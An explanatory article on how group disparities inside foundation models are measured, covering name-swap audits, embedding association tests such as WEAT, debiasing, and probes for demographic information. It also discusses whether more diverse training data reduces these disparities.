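# Group disparities inside foundation models: how they are measured, and whether more diverse training data reduces them

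## What is measured inside a model, and what counts as a disparity

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term. Its examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which works on images paired with text. To turn an input into an answer, such a model computes long lists of numbers, which often differ between demographic groups, such as men and women or patients of different races. These differences sometimes show up in the model's answers too. Whether training on more diverse data reduces them depends on which difference one measures and what "diverse" means.

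### From an input to activations

Foundation models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image model may detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

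For text, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model looks up a list of numbers in a table. Every layer then adds two things to that list. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "doctor" can pick up something from a "she" a few words before. A feedforward block adds the result of a further calculation at that one position. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ therefore computes

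$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention} + \text{feedforward}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each list $x_i^l$ is an activation: the numbers that a model computes at one layer for one input, or for one position in it. Many models also give out a single activation as their summary of a word, sentence, image or recording, and that summary is an embedding. (Ferrando and colleagues use "embedding" for the list that the model looks up at the start, which is common too.)

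A model's weights are set in two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a collection of radiological images. Both rounds change the weights and therefore the activations, so either can introduce a group difference. A model that a hospital fine-tunes on carefully balanced scans can still have group differences from its pretraining data. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged (a "frozen" model) and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations.

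### Testing answers and testing activations

The simplest way to look for a group difference is to change a name and compare the model's answers, without examining its internals. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the call-backs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied it to fourteen language models, testing each on 24,024 pairs of candidates in which only the first and last names differed. The direction of the bias had reversed across model generations, and only one of the fourteen models favoured White-coded names.

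Such results are sensitive to how the question is asked. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, across hiring, lending and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction for multiple testing, and that switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects comparable in size to the demographic ones.

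It also matters which answer one compares. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four language models 8,373 real mortgage applications in two versions. One kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, with its large minority population. The other substituted the figures of a majority-White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the first version and 34.0% of the second. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in denials. But among applications that Mistral denied both ways, the minority version drew significantly more stated reasons for denial in 12 of 15 comparisons. An audit of approvals alone would have passed it. (The match on neighbourhood income is close but inexact, so a little of the effect could come from income.)

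Internal tests measure a model's activations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged the activations for sentences in which a user sounds like an expert, then subtracted the average for sentences in which a user sounds like a novice. The result is a direction, and how far a new activation lies along it serves as an "expertise score". They then asked three models professional questions, adding remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and recorded both this score and the reading level of the reply. The expertise score varied with race and gender, while the reading level hardly did. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Income affected both measures. The race and gender results need some caution, since a caption in the paper describes those differences as not significant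 without specifying which measure it means. Reading level also captures only a small part of what a reply contains.

Tests of a model's activations and tests of its answers can disagree, partly because a yes-or-no answer preserves very little of an activation that may hold thousands of numbers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that activations contain a good deal of information that never reaches the model's next-token predictions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some of it may be "leftover" from earlier processing that no later step uses. An internal test can also miss what matters for a particular task, because it looks at one layer or along one direction. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a standard bias test for word embeddings, an older technique, usually did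 not predict unequal performance in two applications, one of them hate-speech detection. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reopened the question, arguing that the two measures should at least target the same bias before they are compared.

### Four senses of disparity

"The model treats the groups differently inside" can mean four things.

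Encoding means group membership can be predicted from the activations better than chance. Association means the model's representation of one group is closer than another's to some concept, such as an occupation or unpleasantness. A feature-quality gap means a probe for a useful task, such as diagnosis, works better for one group than for another. Causal use means changing the group information inside the model changes its behavior.

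An invented model shows how these can differ. It receives notes about job candidates and gives each note an activation of two numbers, $(x, y)$. There are 200 candidates in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group is qualified. The word "surgeon" also has its own activation. The model recommends candidates using a rule based on $x$ and $y$. Four versions of the model follow.

In version 1, everyone in group A has $x=-1$ and everyone in group B has $x=1$. Qualified candidates have $y=1$, and the others have $y=-1$. "Surgeon" is at $(0,3)$, and the model recommends anyone with $y>0$. A probe can predict the group from $x$ without error, but the model's recommendation doesn't depend on $x$.

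Version 2 moves only the word "surgeon", to $(1,3)$. Group B now lies closer to it.

Version 3 puts "surgeon" back and changes the rule so that the model recommends a candidate if $y+0.5x>1$. A qualified member of B scores 1.5 and is recommended, but a qualified member of A scores 0.5 and is not. Changing the A member's $x$ from $-1$ to 1 reverses the decision.

In version 4, $x$ is 0 for everybody and the rule is again $y>0$. Group A is as before, but $y$ is unrelated to qualification in group B, where half of the qualified candidates and half of the unqualified candidates have $y=1$ and the rest have $y=-1$.

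| Version | Group probe, accuracy | Mean distance to "surgeon", A / B | Qualification probe, accuracy, A / B | Does swapping $x$ change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.18 / 3.18 | 100% / 100% | No |
| 2 | 100% | 3.65 / 3.00 | 100% / 100% | No |
| 3 | 100% | 3.18 / 3.18 | 100% / 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 50% | 3.00 / 3.00 | 100% / 50% | No ($x$ is always 0) |

Version 4 is the worrying one for anyone who relies on approval rates, because the model recommends exactly half of each group even though its decisions about group B are random. No probe can distinguish the groups either.

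These properties are only partly independent. If one group is closer to a concept on average, the two groups' activations differ, and a good enough probe will predict group membership better than chance, so association implies some encoding. Causal use also requires encoded group information. However, encoding can occur without association or causal use, and a feature-quality gap can exist without encoding.

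Version 3 also shows that equal decisions don't rule out a disparity inside the model. With a cut-off of 0 instead of 1, the model recommends every qualified candidate in both groups. Swapping $x$ then changes no decision, but it still changes the score, and lowering a qualified candidate's $x$ to $-3$ turns a yes into a no. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models, with equal mortgage decisions despite diverging activations.

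In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) define encoding much as above and point out that it depends on the evaluation data and is not a fixed property of a model. The same frozen model may encode sex on one hospital's patients and barely encode it on another's.

### Three ways to diversify data

"Diverse" is as poorly defined as "disparity". Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Some creators treated size as diversity. Others counted sources rather than people. The Broad Twitter Corpus, for example, covers six English-speaking countries, all Western, and leaves out Botswana and Singapore. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification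 Models* (2026) also finds that papers often leave their definition of diversity unclear.

Three changes to the data matter for group disparities, and each addresses a different fault. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the faults formally.

A group may be rare in the training data. When Yang and colleagues split the training images in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by patient attribute and diagnosis, the largest subgroup had 51,606 images and the smallest had 506. The natural response is to add examples of the rare group or give the existing ones more weight in training.

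A group may instead be common but tied to a label. Suppose most pilots in the training images are men. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, the model's probability for a label $y$ contains the factor

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})},$$

where $a$ is the attribute (here, being a man) and $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that really belong to the label, such as a cockpit and a uniform. When men are over-represented among pilots, the factor exceeds 1 for a man, and the model becomes more confident that he is a pilot with nothing in the cockpit having changed. More pictures of women will not cure this if they show women in other jobs. The data has to break the link between group and label.

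If a group is missing from the training data altogether, there are no examples of it to reweight. Developers have to add data from a new source, such as another hospital, country or language. The new source usually differs in many other ways too, including equipment, disease rates and labelling habits.

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that they helped with some of these faults but not others. The study compared training algorithms rather than the effects of adding data, but it suggests that fixing a group's rarity may not also fix a spurious link.

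Two of the faults have convenient formulas, from Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, who used them to balance the training data of CLIP. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_k$ be the share one wants that group to have. Then

$$\text{group imbalance} = \max_k \left| \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k] \right|,$$

the largest distance between a group's wanted and actual share. (The paper's own term is "representation bias", which invites confusion with a model's internal representations.) Let $y_r$ be 1 if the example carries label $r$. Then

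$$\text{association} = \max_{k,r} \left| \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k=1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k=0] \right|,$$

the largest difference in how often a label occurs inside and outside a group.

Suppose a dataset has 800 images of men and 200 of women, and the target is half each. The imbalance is $|0.5-0.8| = 0.3$. If 80 of the men and 4 of the women are pilots, the rates are 10% and 2%, and the association is the difference, 0.08. Including every image of a woman four times gives 800 images of women, 16 of them pilots, which removes the imbalance but leaves the association at 0.08. Replacing 64 of the male pilots in the original dataset with men in other jobs makes both rates 2%, so the association is zero, but men still make up 80% of the images.

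The formulas measure distance from a target $\pi$ that someone has to choose and defend on other grounds. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave $\pi$ open because the right shares depend on the context.

### When a difference is legitimate

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that blindness to an attribute such as gender, though the easiest way to remove a bias, is a poor goal for a system that has to match pictures with captions. A model with no trace of gender in its activations, for example, could not distinguish "mother" from "father".

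In medicine the cost of blindness has a lower bound. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, observe that organ sizes vary with age and sex, and that breast cancer is far commoner in women, so accurate predictions alone will partly reveal who the patient is. Suppose that a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, and that the activations have exactly the same distribution in both. The model must then predict the disease at one common rate $q$. Its error rate in each group is at least the distance between $q$ and the true rate, so the two error rates sum to at least $|0.30-q| + |q-0.10|$, which is never below 0.20. With $e$ for a group's error rate and $\pi$ now for the disease rate,

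$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

All of that error may fall on one group. Parikh and colleagues, whose paper supersedes the earlier one, tested the argument on real data. On one tabular benchmark, forcing the distributions to match cut the model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates between the groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching the groups only among people with the same true label did much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03, although probes could still detect the group to some extent. Even this milder requirement can do harm if one group's patients tend to be sicker when they arrive, because it forces the model to represent different cases as similar.

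Whether an internal difference is a fault depends on the task. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) likewise notes that the features inside language models that capture demographic information in neutral contexts can bias predictions where race is irrelevant.

Some tasks call for treating groups differently. For example, the US compulsory draft applies only to men, and a model that says otherwise is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 are based on equal treatment, so a model that ignores group differences could get a perfect score on them. The paper separates questions of fact, like the draft, from questions of value, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into a profession where they are underrepresented. A test of value questions has to state the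 value it assumes, and people may reject that value.

Models tend to treat groups equally in such cases, but they may still have the relevant knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether group membership mattered to a question before answering it. On questions where different treatment was the right answer, this beat every other prompting method tested in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

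## Association tests: comparing distances between embeddings

The usual way to test for association is to compare distances between embeddings, with a method that comes from psychology. In the implicit-association test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. People are much faster in the first round, and psychologists take the gap in speed as a measure of how closely people link the ideas. (They also argue about how reliable and valid the test is.)

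*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with distances between embeddings. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) used GloVe, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers. GloVe computes each word's list from the words that occur near it in 840 billion tokens of web text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

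### The formula, worked by hand

The test needs two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say pleasant and unpleasant words). It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score of a single word $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \big(\text{average of } \cos(w,a) \text{ over all } a \in A\big) - \big(\text{average of } \cos(w,b) \text{ over all } b \in B\big),$$

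which is positive if $w$ is more similar to the pleasant words. The effect size compares the two target lists:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(w,A,B) \text{ over all } w \in X \cup Y}.$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that each attribute list holds one word: "love" at $(1,0)$ and "filth" at $(0,1)$.

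| Word | Embedding | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "filth" | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| rose | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| wasp | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| moth | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so $d = 0.88/0.50$, or about 1.76.

A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce such a gap. It divides the same four words into two pairs in every possible way and recomputes the difference in averages each time. The six divisions give 0.88, 0.48, 0, 0, −0.48 and −0.88. Only the real division reaches 0.88, so the probability is one in six. Two words per list can never give a lower probability, so they can never give a convincing result. With eight words per list there are 12,870 divisions.

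Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, $d$ measures how cleanly the lists separate, regardless of how large the differences are. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.76. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that $d$ cannot exceed 2.

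Adding 0.7 to every score also leaves $d$ unchanged, although the wasp and the moth would then be closer to "love" than to "filth". *ML-EAT* (2024) found a real example in Caliskan and colleagues' comparison of young people's names with old people's names. Both sets of names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, the young names more so, but the $d$ of 1.21 could be misread as showing that the old names lean towards unpleasant words. *ML-EAT* therefore reports each group's own associations next to the combined score.

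### What the test found in GloVe

All ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran found associations in the same direction as in humans. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers versus insects and 1.41 for European-American versus African-American names, both for association with pleasantness, and 1.81 for male versus female names with career and family. The human experiments had given 1.35, 1.17 and 0.72, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable because the human tests sample people and the embedding tests sample words. An embedding result is something like an average over everyone who wrote the text, so it cannot show how the writers differ.

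A companion test on 50 occupations provides the best evidence that WEAT measures something real. How strongly an occupation's embedding leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. This also makes the word "bias" awkward, since part of what the test measures is accurate information about who does which job. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that text contains both openly stated prejudice and unstated associations, and that WEAT mixes the two, even though the human test it is modelled on was meant to isolate unstated associations.

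### From words to sentences and images

Newer language models give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so "Katie" has no single embedding to test. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here.", then applied the WEAT formulas to the embeddings of those sentences. This let them test stereotypes that are hard to capture in single words, such as the "angry Black woman" stereotype.

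The results were inconsistent. Two of the tests are very similar, one pairing men and women with maths and the arts, the other with science and the arts. For BERT, the sentence versions gave $p$-values of 0.00001 and 0.14. Three other tests pair names with pleasantness using smaller and smaller word lists, so the evidence should weaken from one to the next. It did for a simple average of GloVe embeddings, but for ELMo, an early language model, the $p$-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues suspect that the templates were less neutral than intended. "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." differ slightly in meaning, and in such short sentences these differences may outweigh the effect of the name. They also suspect that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare these embeddings. They advise treating a positive result as evidence of bias only in the sentences tested, and not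 taking a negative result as evidence that there is no bias.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentences but took the activation of the word of interest, because embeddings of whole sentences can understate bias. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped the templates as well. They collected natural sentences containing the test words from Reddit comments, drew one sentence at random for each word, and computed $d$. They repeated this 10,000 times and pooled the results as a medical review pools trials:

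$$d_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance within draw $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is how much the true effect varies from one set of sentences to another.

The pooled effects for career and family were 1.27 in ELMo, 0.92 in BERT and 0.36 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Guo and Caliskan's conclusion that GPT-2 was the least biased of the four models they tested is doubtful, because GPT-2 also scored only 0.14 on flowers and insects, and −0.27 on musical instruments and weapons, which puts the weapons closer to the pleasant words. The test missed these obvious associations in GPT-2, so it is probably not sensitive enough to rule out racial or gender bias in that model. The $p$-values, most of them below $10^{-30}$, don't make the conclusion more convincing. With 10,000 draws, even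 an effect of 0.02 had a $p$-value below $10^{-7}$, and every draw reused the same short word lists.

In an image, no single pixel stands for "rose" as a token does in text, so Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, used one embedding for each whole image. They tested two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which were trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million web photographs without the labels. For the abstract idea of pleasantness, they used pictures of things that people rate as pleasant, such as rainbows, because a web search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and images of the word itself.

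Eight of the 15 tests matched the known human result in at least one of the two models. Steed and Caliskan also checked for false alarms by randomly shuffling the images of the flower-insect test 1,000 times. The $p$-value fell below 0.1 in 10.3% of the shuffles, close to the 10% expected by chance. But the measured bias depended a good deal on the choice of layer. The features that iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little bias, while those from layer 20 of 48, which are better for recognising objects, showed much more. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) later applied 39 such tests to a wider range of image models.

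### What moves the score

Several of these studies ran the same comparison twice with different materials, and the answers could change a lot.

| Comparison | Model | First version | Second version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black people, pleasantness | iGPT | −0.62 (6 photos per group) | 1.16 (40 other photos per group) | Steed and Caliskan |
| Men and women, science and liberal arts | iGPT | 0.44 (races unequally represented) | 0.00 (equal numbers of White and Black people) | Steed and Caliskan |
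| European- and African-American names, pleasantness | Averaged GloVe | 1.41 (single words) | 0.52 (template sentences) | May and colleagues |
| European- and African-American names, pleasantness | GPT-2 | −0.19 (freely sampled sentences) | 0.09 (same sentences for every model) | Guo and Caliskan |

Steed and Caliskan attribute most of their missing effects to small samples, and six photographs are too few to establish even the direction of an effect. But in the second row, both versions used 40 images per group, so sample size can't explain why the gender effect disappeared when the racial mix of the photographs changed.

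Word frequency can also affect the results. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some African-American names from the original psychology experiment because they were too rare in the web text, then deleted the same number of European-American names at random. This made the lists equal in length but did not match the names by frequency. If rare words tend to lie in their own part of the embedding space, a test of race will partly measure rarity. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns more generally that an effect size may be an artefact of how the word vectors are distributed, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

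Cosine similarity is less reliable in newer models because their activations tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words look similar. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to project the activations onto the dimension of interest, such as pleasantness, and compare their positions only along that dimension.

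Another remedy is to train the measure. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) starts from harmless choices between two words, such as which of two numbers is larger, and trains a probe to predict the language model's choice from the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of the two words:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\beta \cdot (h_i - h_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ is the direction that training finds. The same $\beta$ then scores pairs of nationalities or religions, including pairs that the model declines to compare when asked. This ties the measure to choices that the model really makes, which WEAT never does. However, a direction that means "larger" for numbers need not mean "better" for religions, so the step from harmless pairs to contested ones needs evidence of its own.

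Most of these faults can be repaired. Researchers can balance the photographs, sample many natural sentences, and publish the separate similarities behind $d$. They can also run the flowers-and-insects test first and discard any model or layer that fails it. These repairs change results, as when the gender effect in iGPT vanished, so scores from older studies without them deserve little weight.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

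Even a well-measured association may have no effect on what a model does. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT, a word-embedding test, with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation across settings. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports that Delobelle and colleagues (2022) found that embedding-based measures correlate poorly with each other and with behaviour.

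The early evidence is arguably narrow. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that it came mostly from fixed word embeddings and from tasks such as detecting toxic language or identifying whom a pronoun refers to. In later work on pretrained language models, some studies that fine-tuned the models found weak or negligible correlations, while others that used prompts, or had the models write summaries, found stronger ones.

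*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes the low correlations in earlier studies to their choice of metrics. Those studies measured bias in the pretrained model with one metric and bias in the task with another, so a low correlation could mean either that the two biases are unrelated or that the metrics don't match. The paper reports that biases do carry over from pretrained models to tasks when researchers use the same metric for both. This is good evidence that bias from pretraining matters, but it is weaker support for WEAT, because a shared metric must also work on the task, and distances between embeddings usually don't.

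The test materials are a further explanation. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats a bias test as a detector and calculates how often it should succeed. Detection was perfect (an AUROC of 1.0) on artificial text that differs only in the group cue, but AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where guessing would score 0.5. Association tests usually use artificial text, while applications process realistic text, in which the group cue is much fainter.

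Tests of models' behaviour also disagree with each other. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* compared ten tools that examine only models' answers, on ten leading models, and the tools ranked the models differently. An embedding score could hardly agree with all of them, so a poor correlation with any one of them is weaker evidence against the score than it seems.

These replies explain why association scores might fail to predict behaviour, but they don't show that the scores do predict it. The newest evidence is also discouraging. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* concludes that a model's linking of groups with status is not a reliable sign that group membership will affect its decisions, so finding out whether it does requires testing the decisions themselves. A low association score can also reflect poor embeddings rather than less bias. Among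 the 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), those with stronger flower-insect associations tended to perform better on ordinary tasks.

Some researchers apply the psychological test to models' answers rather than their embeddings. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this trial by trial and finds lopsided associations under controlled conditions in some models but not in others.

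### What remains after debiasing

Researchers who see association scores as a fault can edit the embeddings until the scores fall to zero. One common method finds a gender direction, roughly the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", and removes it from the embedding of every word that should be neutral.

Association scores can be zero even when embeddings still group occupations by gender. In a two-dimensional example, "man" is at $(1,0)$ and "woman" is at $(-1,0)$. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are near $(-0.5,1)$, while "captain" and "mechanic" are near $(0.5,-1)$. Setting the first coordinate of all four occupations to zero moves the first pair to about $(0,1)$ and the second to about $(0,-1)$. Each occupation now has a cosine of 0 with both "man" and "woman", so its association score is zero. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", and the second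 coordinate alone separates the occupations by the gender they were originally associated with.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real debiased embeddings. Words that had leaned strongly towards one gender before debiasing still clustered together afterwards. The debiasing had removed the direct association with gendered words but left gender encoded in the relations among the other words. WEAT measures only association with chosen words, so a developer can't take a zero score as proof that the gender information is gone. A classifier working on the edited embeddings could still treat the formerly "female" jobs as a group.

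## Reading group membership from language models

Association scores can miss group information that a classifier would find, so training a classifier is a more direct test of whether a model encodes group membership. Researchers run texts through a frozen language model, save its activations, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the writer's group from them.

### Building a probe

To test whether a chatbot's activations reveal a user's gender, researchers first choose the groups and the cues that signal them, such as a statement ("I'm a woman"), a name, a job or a way of writing. They then write or collect texts containing those cues and try to keep everything else unrelated to the group. If the women in the texts mostly asked about recipes and the men about engines, a probe could succeed by detecting the topic.

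Next, researchers save one activation per text, at a chosen layer and token position. They often choose the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole text. They usually try every layer and keep the best one, which inflates the score. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, calculated how large this effect can be when comparing activations in the language model Mistral-7B with survey data. With pure noise, the best of 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention blocks) would still reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 one time in twenty. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer or head on some of the data and reporting the score on the rest.

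The usual probe is a logistic regression. With $z$ for the activation, it computes

$$P(\text{woman} \mid z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $z$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. If $w = (2,-1)$ and $b = 0.5$, an activation of $(1, 0.5)$ gives $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and an activation of $(-0.5, 1)$ gives $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.18$. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

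$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for text $i$. The first part is large when the probe gives the true group a low probability. The second part penalises large weights.

An activation often has more dimensions than the study has texts, so a linear probe can fit its training texts perfectly even if the labels are random. A probe should therefore be judged only on unseen texts, which must differ from the training texts in more than wording. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* kept both members of each matched pair in the same split and never used the same sentence template in both training and test data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probed language models' social judgments, went further and trained on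 seven types of scenario, then tested on an eighth.

### From stated groups to names and jobs

For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 synthetic messages in which users state their gender (man or woman), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each message also mentions someone from a different group, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe can't succeed just by spotting the word "rich". They translated a quarter of the messages into ten other languages and trained a separate probe for each attribute at each layer, using the last token's activation.

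The probes averaged an AUROC of at least 0.99 on messages held out from training in the three larger models, and 0.921 in the smallest, OLMo2-1B. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also applied the probes, without retraining, to messages in which users mention only a job, and compared the scores with US labour statistics.

| Model | AUROC for stated groups | Correlation between gender score and share of women in the job | Correlation between class score and hourly wage |
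|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |

In Magistral, the probes also distinguished typically male from typically female first names with an AUROC of 0.989, and last names common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUROC of 0.984. For sports, foods, vehicles and other items, GPT-OSS's scores put 80.3% of pairs in the same order as a survey of 398 Americans did on gender and race. On class, the figure was 68.3%. Chance would give 50%.

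These indirect results are better evidence than the near-perfect scores in the first column. When a user has just written "I'm a woman", a high score mainly shows that the last activation retains the message's content. But a probe trained on such statements would give the expected results for "nurse" or "Jamal" only if the model represented these words somewhat like the statements.

Because OLMo's training text is public, the study could also compare the model with its data. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, the share of women among people described as doing a job correlated at 0.795 with the probe's gender score for that job. For sports, the correlation was 0.776. This fits the idea that gender imbalances in the text produce imbalances in the activations, but the text also reflects the real workforce, and we can't tell from a correlation in one model what a different corpus would have produced.

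In the last part of the study, on career advice, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 chose between two jobs for a user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, across 200 pairs. GPT-5 declined over 98% of the questions that began "As a man" or "As a woman", but it answered when the only hint of gender was a stored note about the user's sport. It recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases where the sport was one that the probes associate with men. For sports associated with women, the paper gives 62.5%, but its text describes this as the rate of male jobs while a figure caption describes it as the rate of stereotypical advice. The sport therefore shifts the rate of male jobs by about 20 percentage points if the text is correct, and by about 45 if the caption is.

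Both shifts are large, but their link to the probes is indirect. GPT-5's activations are not public, so the study could measure only its answers. A sport may also suggest a job for reasons other than gender, such as a love of team games. Only the developer of a closed model can run these probes on it. The developer could naturally publish the results by group in the system card, which describes a new model's tests and risks.

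### What makes a probe credible

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested their probes on new phrasings and longer conversations, but they report neither a control task nor a baseline that uses only the words of the prompt. Both checks help detect probes that score well but reveal little about the model.

A control task checks whether the probe has done the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The language model can't have learned anything about random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

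$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, a linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer raised accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much more able to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer of ELMo looks better. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

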